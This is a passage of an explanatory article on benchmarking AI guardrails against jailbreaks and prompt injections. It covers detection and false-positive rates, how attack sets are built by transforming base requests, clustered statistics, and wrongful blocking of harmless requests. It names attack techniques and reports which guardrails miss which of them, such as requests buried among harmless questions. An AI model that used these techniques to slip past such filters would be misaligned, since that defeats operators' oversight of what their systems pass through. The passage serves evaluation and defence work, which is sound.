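# Benchmarking AI guardrails against adversarial attacks without degrading policy enforcement

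## What a guardrail does and what a test of it must measure

A guardrail is a software filter that sits outside an AI language model, inspects the text going into or out of the model, and blocks whatever the operator's rules forbid. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training is imperfect, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model often cannot change the model. An operator can add a filter to any model without altering it. When *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field, filtering was already the most widely used defence in production.

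Anyone can make such a filter block more attacks by making it block more of everything. A benchmark (a fixed set of test inputs with an agreed way of scoring them) has to distinguish that kind of gain from a real improvement.

### One request through a deployed system

An airline's assistant might be able to search the web, read bookings and change flights. A customer whose flight has been cancelled asks it for another one. An input filter checks the message first. If the message passes, it goes to the model, which starts a search for alternatives. The system then handles text that the customer didn't write.

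Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four points at which a guardrail can scan an agent (a model that acts through tools): the user's input, the call the agent proposes to send to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. For the airline, a guardrail could check the search before it goes out, the web page that comes back, and the answer to the customer. In Foundry, an agent's own guardrail fully overrides the underlying model's guardrail, so if the agent's guardrail doesn't scan tool calls, they go out unscanned even when the model's guardrail is set to scan them. A test result therefore applies to the configuration tested and may not hold for another.

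Input and output guardrails catch different things. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, counts checks on user input, tool results and stored memory as input guardrails, and checks on answers and tool calls as output guardrails. An output guardrail can stop an attack that looked innocent as input and does harm only when the agent acts. It also takes more time and computation, because it must wait for the model and usually has more text to process.

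Many guardrails produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which the filter blocks. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), an evaluation of one such filter, tested two arrangements. One blocked every prompt with a harmfulness score of 0.50 or more. The other blocked prompts that scored 0.90 or more and passed those below 0.30. For prompts in between, it let the model answer and then scored the answer. Of the 774 prompts that the model answered without a filter, 79 fell in this middle band, so about a tenth of them needed the slower second check. Microsoft uses named severity levels where Jev uses a number. "Low" flags content of low severity and above, while "High" flags only the most severe. The documentation calls "Low" the least restrictive setting, although it flags the most content.

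What the user sees after a block varies. In the formal definition in *SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreak guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), the guardrail returns "allow" or "block", and a block replaces the model's answer with a safe one, such as a short apology. Commercial products are more elaborate. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, most blocked requests to its Fable models go to a less capable model, with a notice to the user and a label on the answer. If the user has turned this switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked outright. The checks also cover files, search results and connected services, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block, sometimes in the middle of an answer. A program that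 calls the model directly gets a stop code, but according to Anthropic's developer guide, the same code also covers refusals by the model itself.

These details determine how serious a mistake is. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, treats a block at the gateway as final because the input never reaches the model, whereas a user can sometimes get around a model's refusal by rephrasing. That is right for a plain gateway but less true of a product that hands the request to a second model or invites the user to edit and retry.

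### Kinds of guardrail

The simplest guardrails match text against fixed rules or patterns. Most guardrails now being tested are some kind of language model, and they differ mainly in where the rules are.

A small trained classifier learns its rules from many labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, and returns a label or a score. Meta's Llama Guard is the standard early example. Changing the rules means retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", its written rules for what to block and allow, then produced new training data from it and retrained the classifier. The work took several weeks.

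An alternative that needs no training is to prompt a general language model to judge whether a text is harmful. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 guardrails, including both specialised systems and general models used in this way. The best of each type detected between 93% and 95% of plainly harmful requests, and the specialised systems were typically about five times faster across harmful requests and harmful answers together. The general models did better on jailbreaks. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of harmless prompts that were written like jailbreaks, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. Waibl and colleagues suggest that many specialised systems have learned to react to the surface features of attacks, which would explain the gap, but their experiment does not isolate the cause.

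Some guardrails take a written policy as input, along with the text to check, so operators can change the policy without retraining the model. This is useful because, according to *LPG* (2026), operators' constraints change faster than any retraining cycle. But the guardrail has to find the clauses that apply and reason from them to a verdict, and *LPG* found existing guardrails that write out their reasoning to be more than ten times slower. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model of this kind, reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it, and that it is too slow and expensive to run easily on everything. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its own internal version examines.

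### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and plain violations

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean "jailbreaking", but the programmer Willison (2024) objected that the two "are not the same thing". A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user tries to make the model break its rules. A prompt injection is text meant to replace the instructions the model should follow, typically planted in a web page or document by a third party. In the airline's case, a customer who presents a forbidden request as fiction is attempting a jailbreak. If a hotel page contains hidden instructions to forward the customer's booking details, that is a prompt injection, and the customer is its victim.

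Jailbreaks and prompt injections can overlap. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also recognises direct prompt injection, in which the main user supplies the overriding instructions, and one of its examples is a user injecting a jailbreak.

An ordinary policy violation is a plain request for something the policy forbids, such as an airline customer asking for another passenger's phone number. The request has none of the signs of an attack that a guardrail might be trained to spot, so the guardrail must check the policy to decide whether to allow it.

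Pooling all this into one score hides large differences. In BELLS-O, the dedicated detector PIGuard caught 92.1% of prompt injections while flagging 0.3% of harmless inputs, and no general model caught more than 69.2% of the injections. The general models were at a disadvantage because their prompt told them to look for harm and did not mention injected instructions. Results also depend on how inputs are labeled. Waibl and colleagues judge intent, so they label a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as harmless, and flagging it counts as a false positive. In a test for detecting jailbreak wrappers, the same flag would be a correct detection.

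### The basic rates

Suppose a test contains 100 attacks and 400 harmless requests, and a guardrail sorts them as follows (the counts are invented):

| | Attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail blocks | 90 (correct) | 20 (wrongful block) |
| Guardrail passes | 10 (missed attack) | 380 (correct) |
| Total | 100 | 400 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 20 out of 400, or 5%. Each rate uses only one column, so neither depends on the mix of attacks and harmless inputs in the test. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, does depend on that mix and falls as attacks become rarer.

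The attack success rate also depends on how the model responds to the ten attacks the guardrail missed. If the model refuses six and complies with four, the attack success rate is 4 out of 100, or 4%. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows it and the model produces harmful content. They separately report the share of attacks that get past the guardrail, which here would be 10%.

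A guardrail that blocks every input has a detection rate of 100% and reduces the attack success rate to zero. Its false-positive rate is also 100%, which makes the assistant useless. A test made up only of attacks contains no benign inputs, so it can't measure false positives and gives this guardrail a perfect score.

A ranking by detection alone can favor a guardrail that also flags many harmless prompts. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, had the highest jailbreak detection rate in BELLS-O at its default setting, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Those prompts were harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, so the 81.9% figure is weak evidence of how often the guardrail would block ordinary customers.

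Overblocking is sometimes deliberate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would hurt many legitimate users, because it considered misuse in that field potentially catastrophic. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. A test needs harmless questions to detect that improvement and dangerous ones to check whether the narrower classifier still catches them. Anthropic reports that it generally does, but gives no figure.

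### Testing a model and testing a guardrail

The best-known collections of attacks come from benchmarks built to test models. In HarmBench, an attack method turns each of 510 harmful behaviours into prompts, the target model responds, and a classifier decides whether the response shows the behaviour. JailbreakBench (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) works in much the same way with 100 behaviours. Both can test a model with a filter, but the resulting attack success rate measures the filter and the model together.

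In the invented example, the attack success rate rises from 4% to 10% if the model behind the guardrail complies with everything, and falls to zero if the model refuses all ten missed attacks. The guardrail performs identically in every case. Shire and Kim object that end-to-end attack success "conflates detector behavior with downstream model compliance", and they count an attack as successful as soon as the detector lets it through.

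Scoring the responses also adds noise. Mazeika and colleagues found that under older scoring methods, which searched the response for set phrases, changing the maximum response length could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three human experts and found agreement ranging from 56.0% to 90.7%. These problems don't apply to an input filter, because it makes its decision before the model responds.

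Waibl and colleagues argue that running the prompts from these benchmarks through the guardrail alone and counting the blocks is also a poor test. Many of the prompts were found by searching for whatever would break one particular model, so the score partly reflects that model's weaknesses, while a guardrail should block a dangerous request whether or not it would have worked. Old jailbreaks carried over from an undefended model also weren't designed to get past the guardrail. Chao and colleagues say that such attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate, and that a proper test uses attacks tailored to the defence.

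HarmBench contains only harmful behaviours, so it cannot measure how often a guardrail blocks harmless requests. JailbreakBench does better because it pairs each harmful behaviour with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. This catches defences that react to keywords, but Chao and colleagues offer it as a sanity check and concede that providers might disagree about some of the cases. With only 100 harmless requests, a single wrongful block changes the rate by one percentage point.

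Whole-system testing is still useful, because a guardrail that catches only the attacks the model would have refused anyway can have a good detection rate and add no protection. People need the detector's own rates to choose between guardrails, and they also need the attack success rate to decide whether the finished assistant is safe to launch.

### What a full benchmark has to cover

A full benchmark measures whether the guardrail blocks attacks, whether it applies the policy correctly, and whether the service keeps working. Most of the attention has gone to blocking attacks.

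A guardrail must allow what the policy permits as well as block what it forbids. Suppose the airline lets its assistant discuss a booking only with the passenger or a travel agent named on the file. A guardrail that blocks every third party will stop every violation of this rule, but it will also wrongly turn away the named agents. This error can occur without an attack, so a detection rate on jailbreaks will not reveal it. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests policy application directly by giving guardrails a policy and checking whether they can understand single rules, resolve rules that depend on one another, and adapt to unfamiliar policy frameworks. It evaluated ten leading general models and five guardrails that accept custom policies, and found them far from reliable, especially where rules interacted or the policy defined new concepts.

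Wang and colleagues measure a guardrail's effect on the service by its false-positive rate, the extra GPU memory it uses, and the extra delay it adds (average response time with the guardrail minus response time without it). Waibl and colleagues report detection, false positives, delay and cost as separate numbers because the right trade-off depends on the deployment. Both sets of measures are useful for a chatbot, but neither includes whether an agent finishes a multi-step task.

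"Operational integrity", the usual phrase for this side of the problem, has no settled definition. The nearest terms in NIST's taxonomy describe attackers' goals. An "availability breakdown" disrupts other users' timely access to a system, and an "integrity violation" makes the system work against its intended purpose. A badly tuned guardrail can cause much of the same disruption to access without an attacker. Operational integrity here means that the protected system finishes its users' tasks, keeps delay and cost within set limits, and does not interrupt people needlessly. On this definition, it matters where a wrongful block falls, because a block at the input may only make the airline's customer rephrase a message, while a block at a tool call may leave the old flight cancelled and no new one booked.

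## Assembling a large set of attacks

A small set of attacks cannot rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the limits for tests of models. If none of 520 independent prompts draws a harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 0.57%, at 95% confidence. With 2,100 prompts, that limit falls to 0.14%. The same arithmetic applies to attacks that get past a guardrail, so benchmark builders want thousands of attacks. But the calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, and the easiest ways to generate thousands of attacks produce closely related prompts.

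### Where attacks come from

People who try to break chatbots often share the prompts that worked, and researchers collect them. BELLS-O includes one such collection, In-the-Wild Jailbreak Prompts, which has 1,364 attacks after deduplication. Such collections have the advantage that real people used the prompts, but the labels are less certain. Waibl and colleagues kept only the prompts marked as jailbreaks because nobody had verified that the rest were harmless.

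Attacks logged by a working product would be better evidence of what a guardrail faces, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Existing benchmarks differ from ordinary traffic. Kaur compared HarmBench and AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful prompts, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't measure how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

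Competitions produce large numbers of attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) invited the public to attack a simulated email assistant with prompt injections hidden in emails. An attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences failed to flag it, and the assistant then sent a message its user had not asked for. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, which contained 208,095 unique prompts. Participants knew which defences were running and got feedback on every attempt. Before the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close paraphrases of earlier entries, so participants had to find new attacks.

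Abdelnabi and colleagues say prompt-injection benchmarks usually contain 100 to 1,000 attacks built on fixed templates. When they grouped their own prompts by wording into 500 clusters, the 20 largest held between 1,000 and 3,000 prompts each, so no single formula dominates. A different clustering method left 92,615 prompts, about 45% of the total, outside every cluster. Both methods compare vocabulary, so they can separate prompts that use the same trick in different words.

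The competition set also has hardly any variety in its instructions, although it covers a great many ways to disguise them. On three of its four difficulty levels, every participant tried to make the assistant send the same message to the same address.

Writing attacks by hand gives the most control over topic and label, but it is slow, and the attacks reflect the few people who wrote them. Waibl and colleagues wrote 30 harmful requests in each of ten harm categories. They left harm to minors out of this step on ethical grounds. They capped the hand-written share of each category at 30% because their own backgrounds would affect the choice of topics and the style.

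The remaining method, multiplication, applies transformations to a base request, the plain request from which variants are generated. For example, the builder can encode it, translate it or wrap it in a fictional scene. Each new transformation adds one attack per base request, with little extra work. The two largest attack sets in BELLS-O came from this method.

### From 720 requests to 6,406 prompts

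Waibl and colleagues began with 1,400 plain prompts, 100 in each of eleven harm categories and 300 harmless ones. In most categories, 30 of the 100 were hand-written, 40 came from existing safety datasets and 30 came from a language model. Some could not be turned into jailbreaks, because the dataset prompts were often too wordy or indirect for automatic transformation and the hate-speech prompts were mostly statements rather than requests. Removing these left 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The category quotas imply that a language model had written 350 of the 620.

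The transformations cover 13 attack techniques of three kinds. Six disguise the language or symbols of the request, five put psychological pressure on the model or frame the request as legitimate, and two hide the request among harmless questions. The five psychological techniques need a language model to invent a scenario for every prompt, which is expensive, so they share one generation slot. The other eight techniques have a slot each. Each of the 720 base requests goes through all nine slots, for a maximum of 6,480 prompts. Seventy-four translations into languages with little training data still failed the quality audit after five attempts, leaving 6,406 prompts, of which 5,507 are attacks and 899 are harmless requests in the form of an attack.

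BELLS-O adds a second, larger set made with the Behavior Elicitation Tool (BET), a program that combines several attack techniques in one prompt. Waibl and colleagues used BET's 148 building blocks singly, in pairs and in larger random combinations, for a total of 843 configurations. They applied these to one harmful request from each of ten categories and to one harmless request. Some configurations produced no prompt for some requests, so the set has 9,069 prompts, of which 8,233 are attacks.

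BET contains about 40% more prompts than the in-house set, but it has only eleven base requests, compared with 720 in the in-house set.

### Why the number of prompts misleads

A guardrail that reliably recognises a base request as dangerous will probably catch most of its variants, but if it fails to detect the harm in a mildly worded request, most variants of that request will probably get through. After a tester has results for a few variants of a request, the rest therefore add less and less information.

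The correlation ρ measures how strongly the results for variants of one request go together. It is 0 if they behave like unrelated prompts and 1 if the guardrail always catches all of them or none. Take m variants of one request, and let each result have variance σ². If the results were independent, their average would have variance σ²/m. With correlation ρ between each pair, the variance of the average is

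(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise estimate of the detection rate. The factor is 1 when ρ = 0, so every prompt counts in full, and rises to m when ρ = 1, where each base request counts once however many variants it has. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which brought the matching correction to language-model benchmarks, describes it as a "sliding scale" between these two cases.

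The table applies the formula to both sets, first with an illustrative ρ of 0.3 for all prompts and then with the design effects that Waibl and colleagues measured on the attacks alone.

| | In-house set | BET set |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 6,406 | 9,069 |
| Base requests | 720 | 11 |
| Variants per request (m) | 8.9 | 824 |
| Design effect if ρ = 0.3 | 3.4 | 248 |
| Effective number of prompts | about 1,900 | about 37 |
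| Attacks only | 5,507 | 8,233 |
| Measured design effect | 1.8 (median) | about 53 |
| Effective number of attacks | about 3,100 | about 155 |

The measured values correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.10 for the in-house set and 0.06 for BET, so both sets carry more information than the illustration suggests. A ρ near 0.3 does occur elsewhere. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models mention, measured 0.258 among answers to the same prompt, which made its 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. Even at BET's lower measured ρ, its 8,233 attacks are equivalent to about 155 independent ones, far fewer than the smaller in-house set provides.

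More transformations would barely help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of base requests divided by ρ. With eleven requests and a ρ of 0.3, this limit is 36.7, and BET has nearly reached it. Doubling the 843 configurations would double the work of running the test but barely improve its precision. Adding one new base request with a full set of variants would add about three effective prompts.

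The correction is an approximation. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into an exact formula for independent trials, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. Kaur also asks evaluators to publish the number of prompts, ρ and the effective sample size together. None of the nine public safety disclosures that Kaur reviewed gave the information about dependence that a reader would need.

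### Intervals that respect the base requests

A tester can get a fair interval without estimating ρ by using the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole families of variants. For the in-house attacks, the tester draws 620 requests at random, with replacement, from the 620 base requests, and includes all of a request's variants each time it is drawn. The tester then computes the detection rate, repeats the procedure 1,000 times and sorts the results. The 25th and 975th values are the ends of a 95% interval. Resampling individual prompts would break up the families and make the interval too narrow.

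Waibl and colleagues used a simpler method, widening a standard interval by the measured design effect. They report that GPT-5.4, a general model prompted to act as a guardrail, detected 91.8% of the BET attacks, with an interval from 83.7% to 99.8%. If the 8,233 attacks were independent, the interval would run from about 91.2% to 92.4%. How much the interval widens depends on the guardrail as well as the attacks. Lakera Guard flagged 98.8% of the same set, and its interval is only 1.4 percentage points wide, because a guardrail that flags nearly everything has similar detection rates across all ten requests.

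Even these methods become less reliable when there are few base requests. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a classifier tested on texts from a limited number of people, which has the same structure as variants from a limited number of requests. With about 30 texts per person, the plain cluster bootstrap's 95% intervals never reached 95% coverage, and with fewer than 20 people they contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Resampling the people and then the texts of each person drawn raised coverage at 20 people from 91.7% to 94.7%, when both methods included a small correction for extreme rates. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for the standard correction for clustering.

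Anglin gives a formula that reduces the effective sample size further when there are few clusters. With BET's ten harmful requests as the clusters, it lowers the effective sample size from 155 to about 117. No formula can help on the harmless side, because all 836 harmless BET prompts wrap the same sentence, so the data can't be used to estimate how the false-positive rate would change with a different one. Waibl and colleagues rightly give that rate no interval.

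Comparing two guardrails on the same attacks is easier than measuring either one alone. A hard request tends to be hard for both, so taking the difference on each prompt cancels much of the shared difficulty. *Who Gets Named* points out that applying the ordinary design effect to such a comparison would correct it in the wrong direction. The differences can still cluster, because one guardrail may do consistently better on certain requests. Waibl and colleagues therefore used a paired test that groups the differences by base request. All ten pairwise comparisons among the five systems with the highest jailbreak detection were significant when the test treated prompts as independent, and eight remained significant after clustering. The other two pairs differed by about one percentage point.

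Resampling by base request leaves the attack techniques fixed, so the interval describes how the detection rate might change for other requests disguised in the same 13 ways, but not for a new technique. In a competition, the natural unit to resample is the attacker. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the response to the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. The *LLMail-Inject* records include an anonymous team number, so an analyst can resample the roughly 400 teams instead of the 208,095 prompts.

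### How the mix of attacks sets the average

An average detection rate also depends on how many attacks of each type the set contains. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 defences and found that performance varied significantly with the style of jailbreak. Changing the mix of attacks can therefore change the ranking of the same guardrails.

The nine slots in BELLS-O's in-house attack set are nearly equal in size, so the six disguise techniques make up about two thirds of the attacks, and the five psychological techniques together make up one ninth. These shares reflect the cost of generating each prompt, not anything about real attackers. The table shows the average recomputed under two weightings for PIGuard, a dedicated detector, and Mistral Large 3, a general model. It uses the pooled psychological rate for all five of those techniques because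 Waibl and colleagues do not report them separately.

| Detection rate | PIGuard | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised language or symbols (six techniques) | 62.3% | 67.5% |
| Psychological pressure and framing (five, pooled) | 91.3% | 63.1% |
| Burial among harmless questions (two) | 6.1% | 60.3% |
| Average with nine slots weighted equally | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| Average with 13 techniques weighted equally | 64.8% | 64.7% |

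Mistral Large 3 leads by twelve points under one weighting and ties under the other, and both weightings are defensible. An operator could not tell from either average that PIGuard misses nearly every request hidden among harmless questions.

The average detection rate on BET depends on its mix of simple and elaborate attacks. The median dedicated detector caught 58.9% of attacks built from one block, 64.1% of those with two and 78.8% of those with three or more. Elaborate prompts look stranger, so detectors that react to form may spot them more easily. More than a third of BET's attacks have three or more blocks, and a larger share would raise the dedicated detectors' average scores.

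The same choice comes up when a benchmark combines several datasets. Pooling all the prompts weights each dataset by its size (micro-averaging), while averaging the datasets' separate rates weights them equally (macro-averaging). Pooling would give BET 48% of the weight among the jailbreak attacks in BELLS-O. Waibl and colleagues average the four dataset rates instead, which cuts BET's weight to 25% and raises that of In-the-Wild from 8% to 25%. This can change a guardrail's score considerably, because detection rates can vary widely between datasets. The larger version of Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's jailbreak detector, caught 93.1% of the In-the-Wild attacks, 54.3% of the BET attacks and about 17% of the in-house ones.

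Ideally, the weights would match the mix of attacks that a product receives. Without public data on that mix, a benchmark can still publish the rate for each attack type, as BELLS-O does, so that operators can apply weights from their own logs. The worst rate for any single type also matters, because an attacker who finds that weakness can keep using it.

### Fingerprints of the generating model

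Language models have recognisable writing habits, so a benchmark that uses one model to write its prompts can favour guardrails related to that model. Waibl and colleagues encountered this problem with their plain harmful requests. In their first run, Ministral 3B, a small Mistral model, detected about 97% of the requests and beat the other guardrails by a wide margin. An uncensored version of another Mistral model had written 380 of the 1,100 requests.

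They suspected that the generated text carried a fingerprint, a regularity that a related model can detect. To suppress it, they trained a model that was not among the guardrails under test to turn Mistral's phrasing back into something closer to human writing, then used that model to rewrite the 380 requests. Ministral's detection rate fell to about 94%. Nothing else in the set had changed, so the drop of about 33 prompts came entirely from the rewritten requests and amounted to about one in eleven of them. No other guardrail's score changed materially.

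This is good evidence that the original wording had inflated one score. If the rewriting had only made the requests harder to recognise, other guardrails should have scored lower too. The evidence for a fingerprint shared by related models is weaker. Four of the 24 systems on the final leaderboard for these requests belong to the Mistral family or build on it. If the other three were part of that early run, a family-wide fingerprint should have inflated their scores too. The experiment also covers only one generator and one rewriting method, and Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot tell whether a fingerprint is gone or just weaker.

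A later check compared each guardrail's detection of machine-written requests with its detection of all the others. The machine-written requests were slightly easier to detect for 20 of the 24 guardrails, by a median of 2.8 points. The gap ranged from 1.2 to 4.9 points in the Mistral family and was largest for Ministral 3B. Each gap is uncertain by three to six points, so the check could easily miss a small remaining advantage.

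Two Claude models had the largest gaps, Haiku 4.5 at 19.6 points and Sonnet 4.6 at 12.2. Neither had written any of the requests, but Haiku 4.5 had selected the best candidates from the generated pool before the human review. Waibl and colleagues cannot rule out that it favoured requests that are easy for Claude models. A model that only selects prompts may therefore also bias a benchmark. Rewriting the prompts would not remove this bias, because it changes their wording but not which ones were selected.

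The jailbreak set's base requests include the rewritten ones, but the set has further exposure because other language models produced its translations and invented scenarios after the rewriting step.

### Checking the labels

If someone wrongly labels a base request as harmful, the error appears in all nine of its variants in the in-house set. In BET, the same error would affect more than 800 prompts, a tenth of the attacks. The base requests therefore need the closest review. Two of the BELLS-O authors approved every plain request. They checked that each one was unmistakably harmful or harmless, fitted its category and had a clear intent, and that each harmful one involved an identifiable harm to a person, group or institution. They discussed their disagreements but did not use independent annotators or measure how often reviewers agreed.

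A transformation can also make a correct label wrong. A bad translation or an unreadable encoding may no longer contain the request, but the benchmark still counts a miss if a guardrail lets it through. Waibl and colleagues filtered the model-generated jailbreaks automatically, with settings that favored discarding good prompts over keeping bad ones, but they did not record how many they rejected apart from the 74 failed translations. The risk is clearest for requests drawn as pictures made of text characters, which had the lowest median detection rate in the in-house set, 11.6%. Some of those misses may be dangerous, while others may involve text that the protected model could not have read either. BELLS-O cannot separate the two cases because it sends its attacks only to guardrails, not to a model behind them.

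Competition organisers can check labels against outcomes. Of the 208,095 prompts that Abdelnabi and colleagues collected, about 29,000 made the assistant send the forbidden email, and about 3,000 of those also got past the defences. A benchmark limited to prompts that worked has very reliable labels, but it leaves out attempts that failed against the competition's models and might succeed against others. To cover more of the data, Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model label 130,000 prompts, then reviewed 200 of the labels by hand and judged 198 correct. If those 200 were a random sample, the true error rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 3.6%, which would mean up to about 4,700 wrong labels. Leading guardrails often differ by only one or two points, so errors on that scale could change their ranking.

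### Attacks left out on purpose

BELLS-O leaves out multi-turn attacks, in which a user works towards a forbidden answer over several messages. Each step in such an attack depends on the model's previous reply, but BELLS-O includes no model to generate replies, and each guardrail classifies one text at a time. A guardrail could therefore do well on BELLS-O and still miss an attack in which every message looks innocent on its own.

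It also leaves out optimised attacks, which a program finds by trying many variations against a particular model. Waibl and colleagues include prompts in the typical form of these attacks but do not run the search, because its results would depend on the model under attack.

That is a fair reason to exclude attacks optimised against a chatbot, but not attacks optimised against the guardrail itself, which measure the weakness a guardrail test is meant to find. Those attacks are impractical to include because the search would produce different ones for each guardrail, whereas every guardrail must be tested on the same fixed set.

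## Testing for harmless requests wrongly blocked

A guardrail's false-positive rate depends on which harmless prompts it is tested on. In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim's prompt-injection benchmark, one detector with a fixed threshold flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, 31.4% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections, and 48.1% of harmless prompts that Shire and Kim had written to look like injections.

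Rates vary just as widely between published datasets. In *JavelinGuard*, a paper from a guardrail vendor, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) ran Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on several of them. It flagged 1.0% of the harmless prompts in the vendor's own benchmark, 1.6% of those in ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot queries, and 52.4% of those in a dataset that other researchers had used to train a jailbreak detector. It flagged none of the 58 harmless prompts in BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections, but with so few prompts the true rate could still be about 5%. In the model card for *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta reports that the detector catches 97.5% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless prompts on a private benchmark. Operators who can't see those harmless prompts can't tell from this result whether to expect a rate of 1% or 50%.

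Benchmark builders get harmless requests from three main sources: everyday use, prompts written to resemble attacks, and public text on subjects that attacks also mention. The measured false-positive rate differs by source.

### Everyday requests

*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the built-in guardrails of three unnamed cloud platforms on 1,000 harmless prompts, with every safety filter turned on at its strictest setting. The input filters blocked one prompt on Platform 1, six on Platform 2 and 131 on Platform 3.

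The difference between one and six blocked prompts could easily be chance, but Platform 3's 131 blocks are too many for chance to explain. Of those 131 prompts, 95 were maths questions and 25 were requests to review code. All seven prompts blocked on the other two platforms were code review requests. Platform 3's 13.1% rate therefore depends heavily on how many maths questions the researchers included. A tutoring service would see a much higher rate, and an airline would probably see a lower one.

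Platform 3's stricter filtering blocked only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 (114 of 123, compared with 112) but wrongly blocked 125 more harmless prompts. The tests ended before 10 March 2025, and the platforms may have changed since. Palo Alto Networks sells AI security products of its own.

The Unit 42 prompts came from four public datasets, with some additions. Logs of real conversations are closer to what a product receives. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took its harmless prompts from WildChat, a large collection of such logs, and kept only those that WildChat's creators had labelled safe. Three language models then labelled every prompt again by majority vote. This selection can make guardrails look better than they are, because if the process that assigned the safe labels makes the same mistakes as the guardrails under test, it removes the prompts that would have caused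 false positives.

Everyday requests give the best estimate of what most users will experience. But few of them are borderline, so a test needs many to find a guardrail's weak spots. Platform 1's single error in 1,000 prompts is only weak evidence of trouble with code reviews.

### Harmless requests written to resemble attacks

Researchers can find errors faster by writing hard benign requests, which are harmless but resemble an attack in wording, subject or form. An example from Unit 42 is a question about what "kill switch" means in software.

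The first well-known test sets of this kind, XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) and OR-Bench (2024), tested models, but guardrail developers now use both. XSTest checks whether a model refuses safe prompts that only look unsafe, and OR-Bench does the same with a much larger collection. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) compared three guardrails on 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. The OR-Bench prompts were hardly more difficult for these guardrails than the ordinary instructions. Llama Guard blocked 2.20% of the OR-Bench prompts and 1.37% of the ordinary instructions, a difference that chance could explain. The other two blocked at most two prompts in either set, which *HE-Guardrail* attributes to their more permissive rules.

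Li and Liu published NotInject in 2024 to test prompt-injection detectors. It has three sets of 113 harmless prompts containing one, two or three words common in injections. Datta and Rajasekar averaged each detector's false-positive rate over these three sets and a fourth set of harmless prompts from another benchmark. The averages were 98.1% for Meta's first Prompt Guard, 38.3% for a popular open detector from ProtectAI, 11.1% for Li and Liu's detector, 7.5% for Prompt Guard 2 and 6.5% for GPT-4o.

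NotInject separates detectors much better than OR-Bench did in the *HE-Guardrail* test, although the two tests used different detectors. This is probably because a harmless prompt is hard only for a detector that has learned to react to a cue in that prompt. Li and Liu concluded that injection detectors had learned to use certain words as a shortcut, and NotInject consists of harmless prompts that contain those words.

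Later tests added other cues. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) separately tests harmless prompts that contain harmful-looking words. *SelfGuard* (2026), which presents a jailbreak detector for prompts with images, uses three sets of 218 harmless prompts: one with loosely matched text and image, one with alarming words, and one with role-play instructions. On the role-play set, SelfGuard flagged 15 prompts and its three competitors flagged 19, 25 and 74, so its lead over the closest was only four prompts. The three cues also match the signals SelfGuard was designed to analyse, so the test may favour it.

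Whoever writes a set of hard benign prompts has to guess which cues will mislead a detector. Once the set is public, developers can train on similar prompts and improve their scores without fixing the general problem. Shire and Kim tested whether this happens.

### How PIDS-Bench is built

PIDS-Bench contains 40,479 different prompts, all single messages in English. Most belong to a main collection of attacks and ordinary harmless prompts, which is split into 27,093 for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing. Shire and Kim put every paraphrase of a prompt in the same part as the original, so no detector could be trained on one version and tested on another. They also published digital fingerprints of the files, which would reveal any later change to the test.

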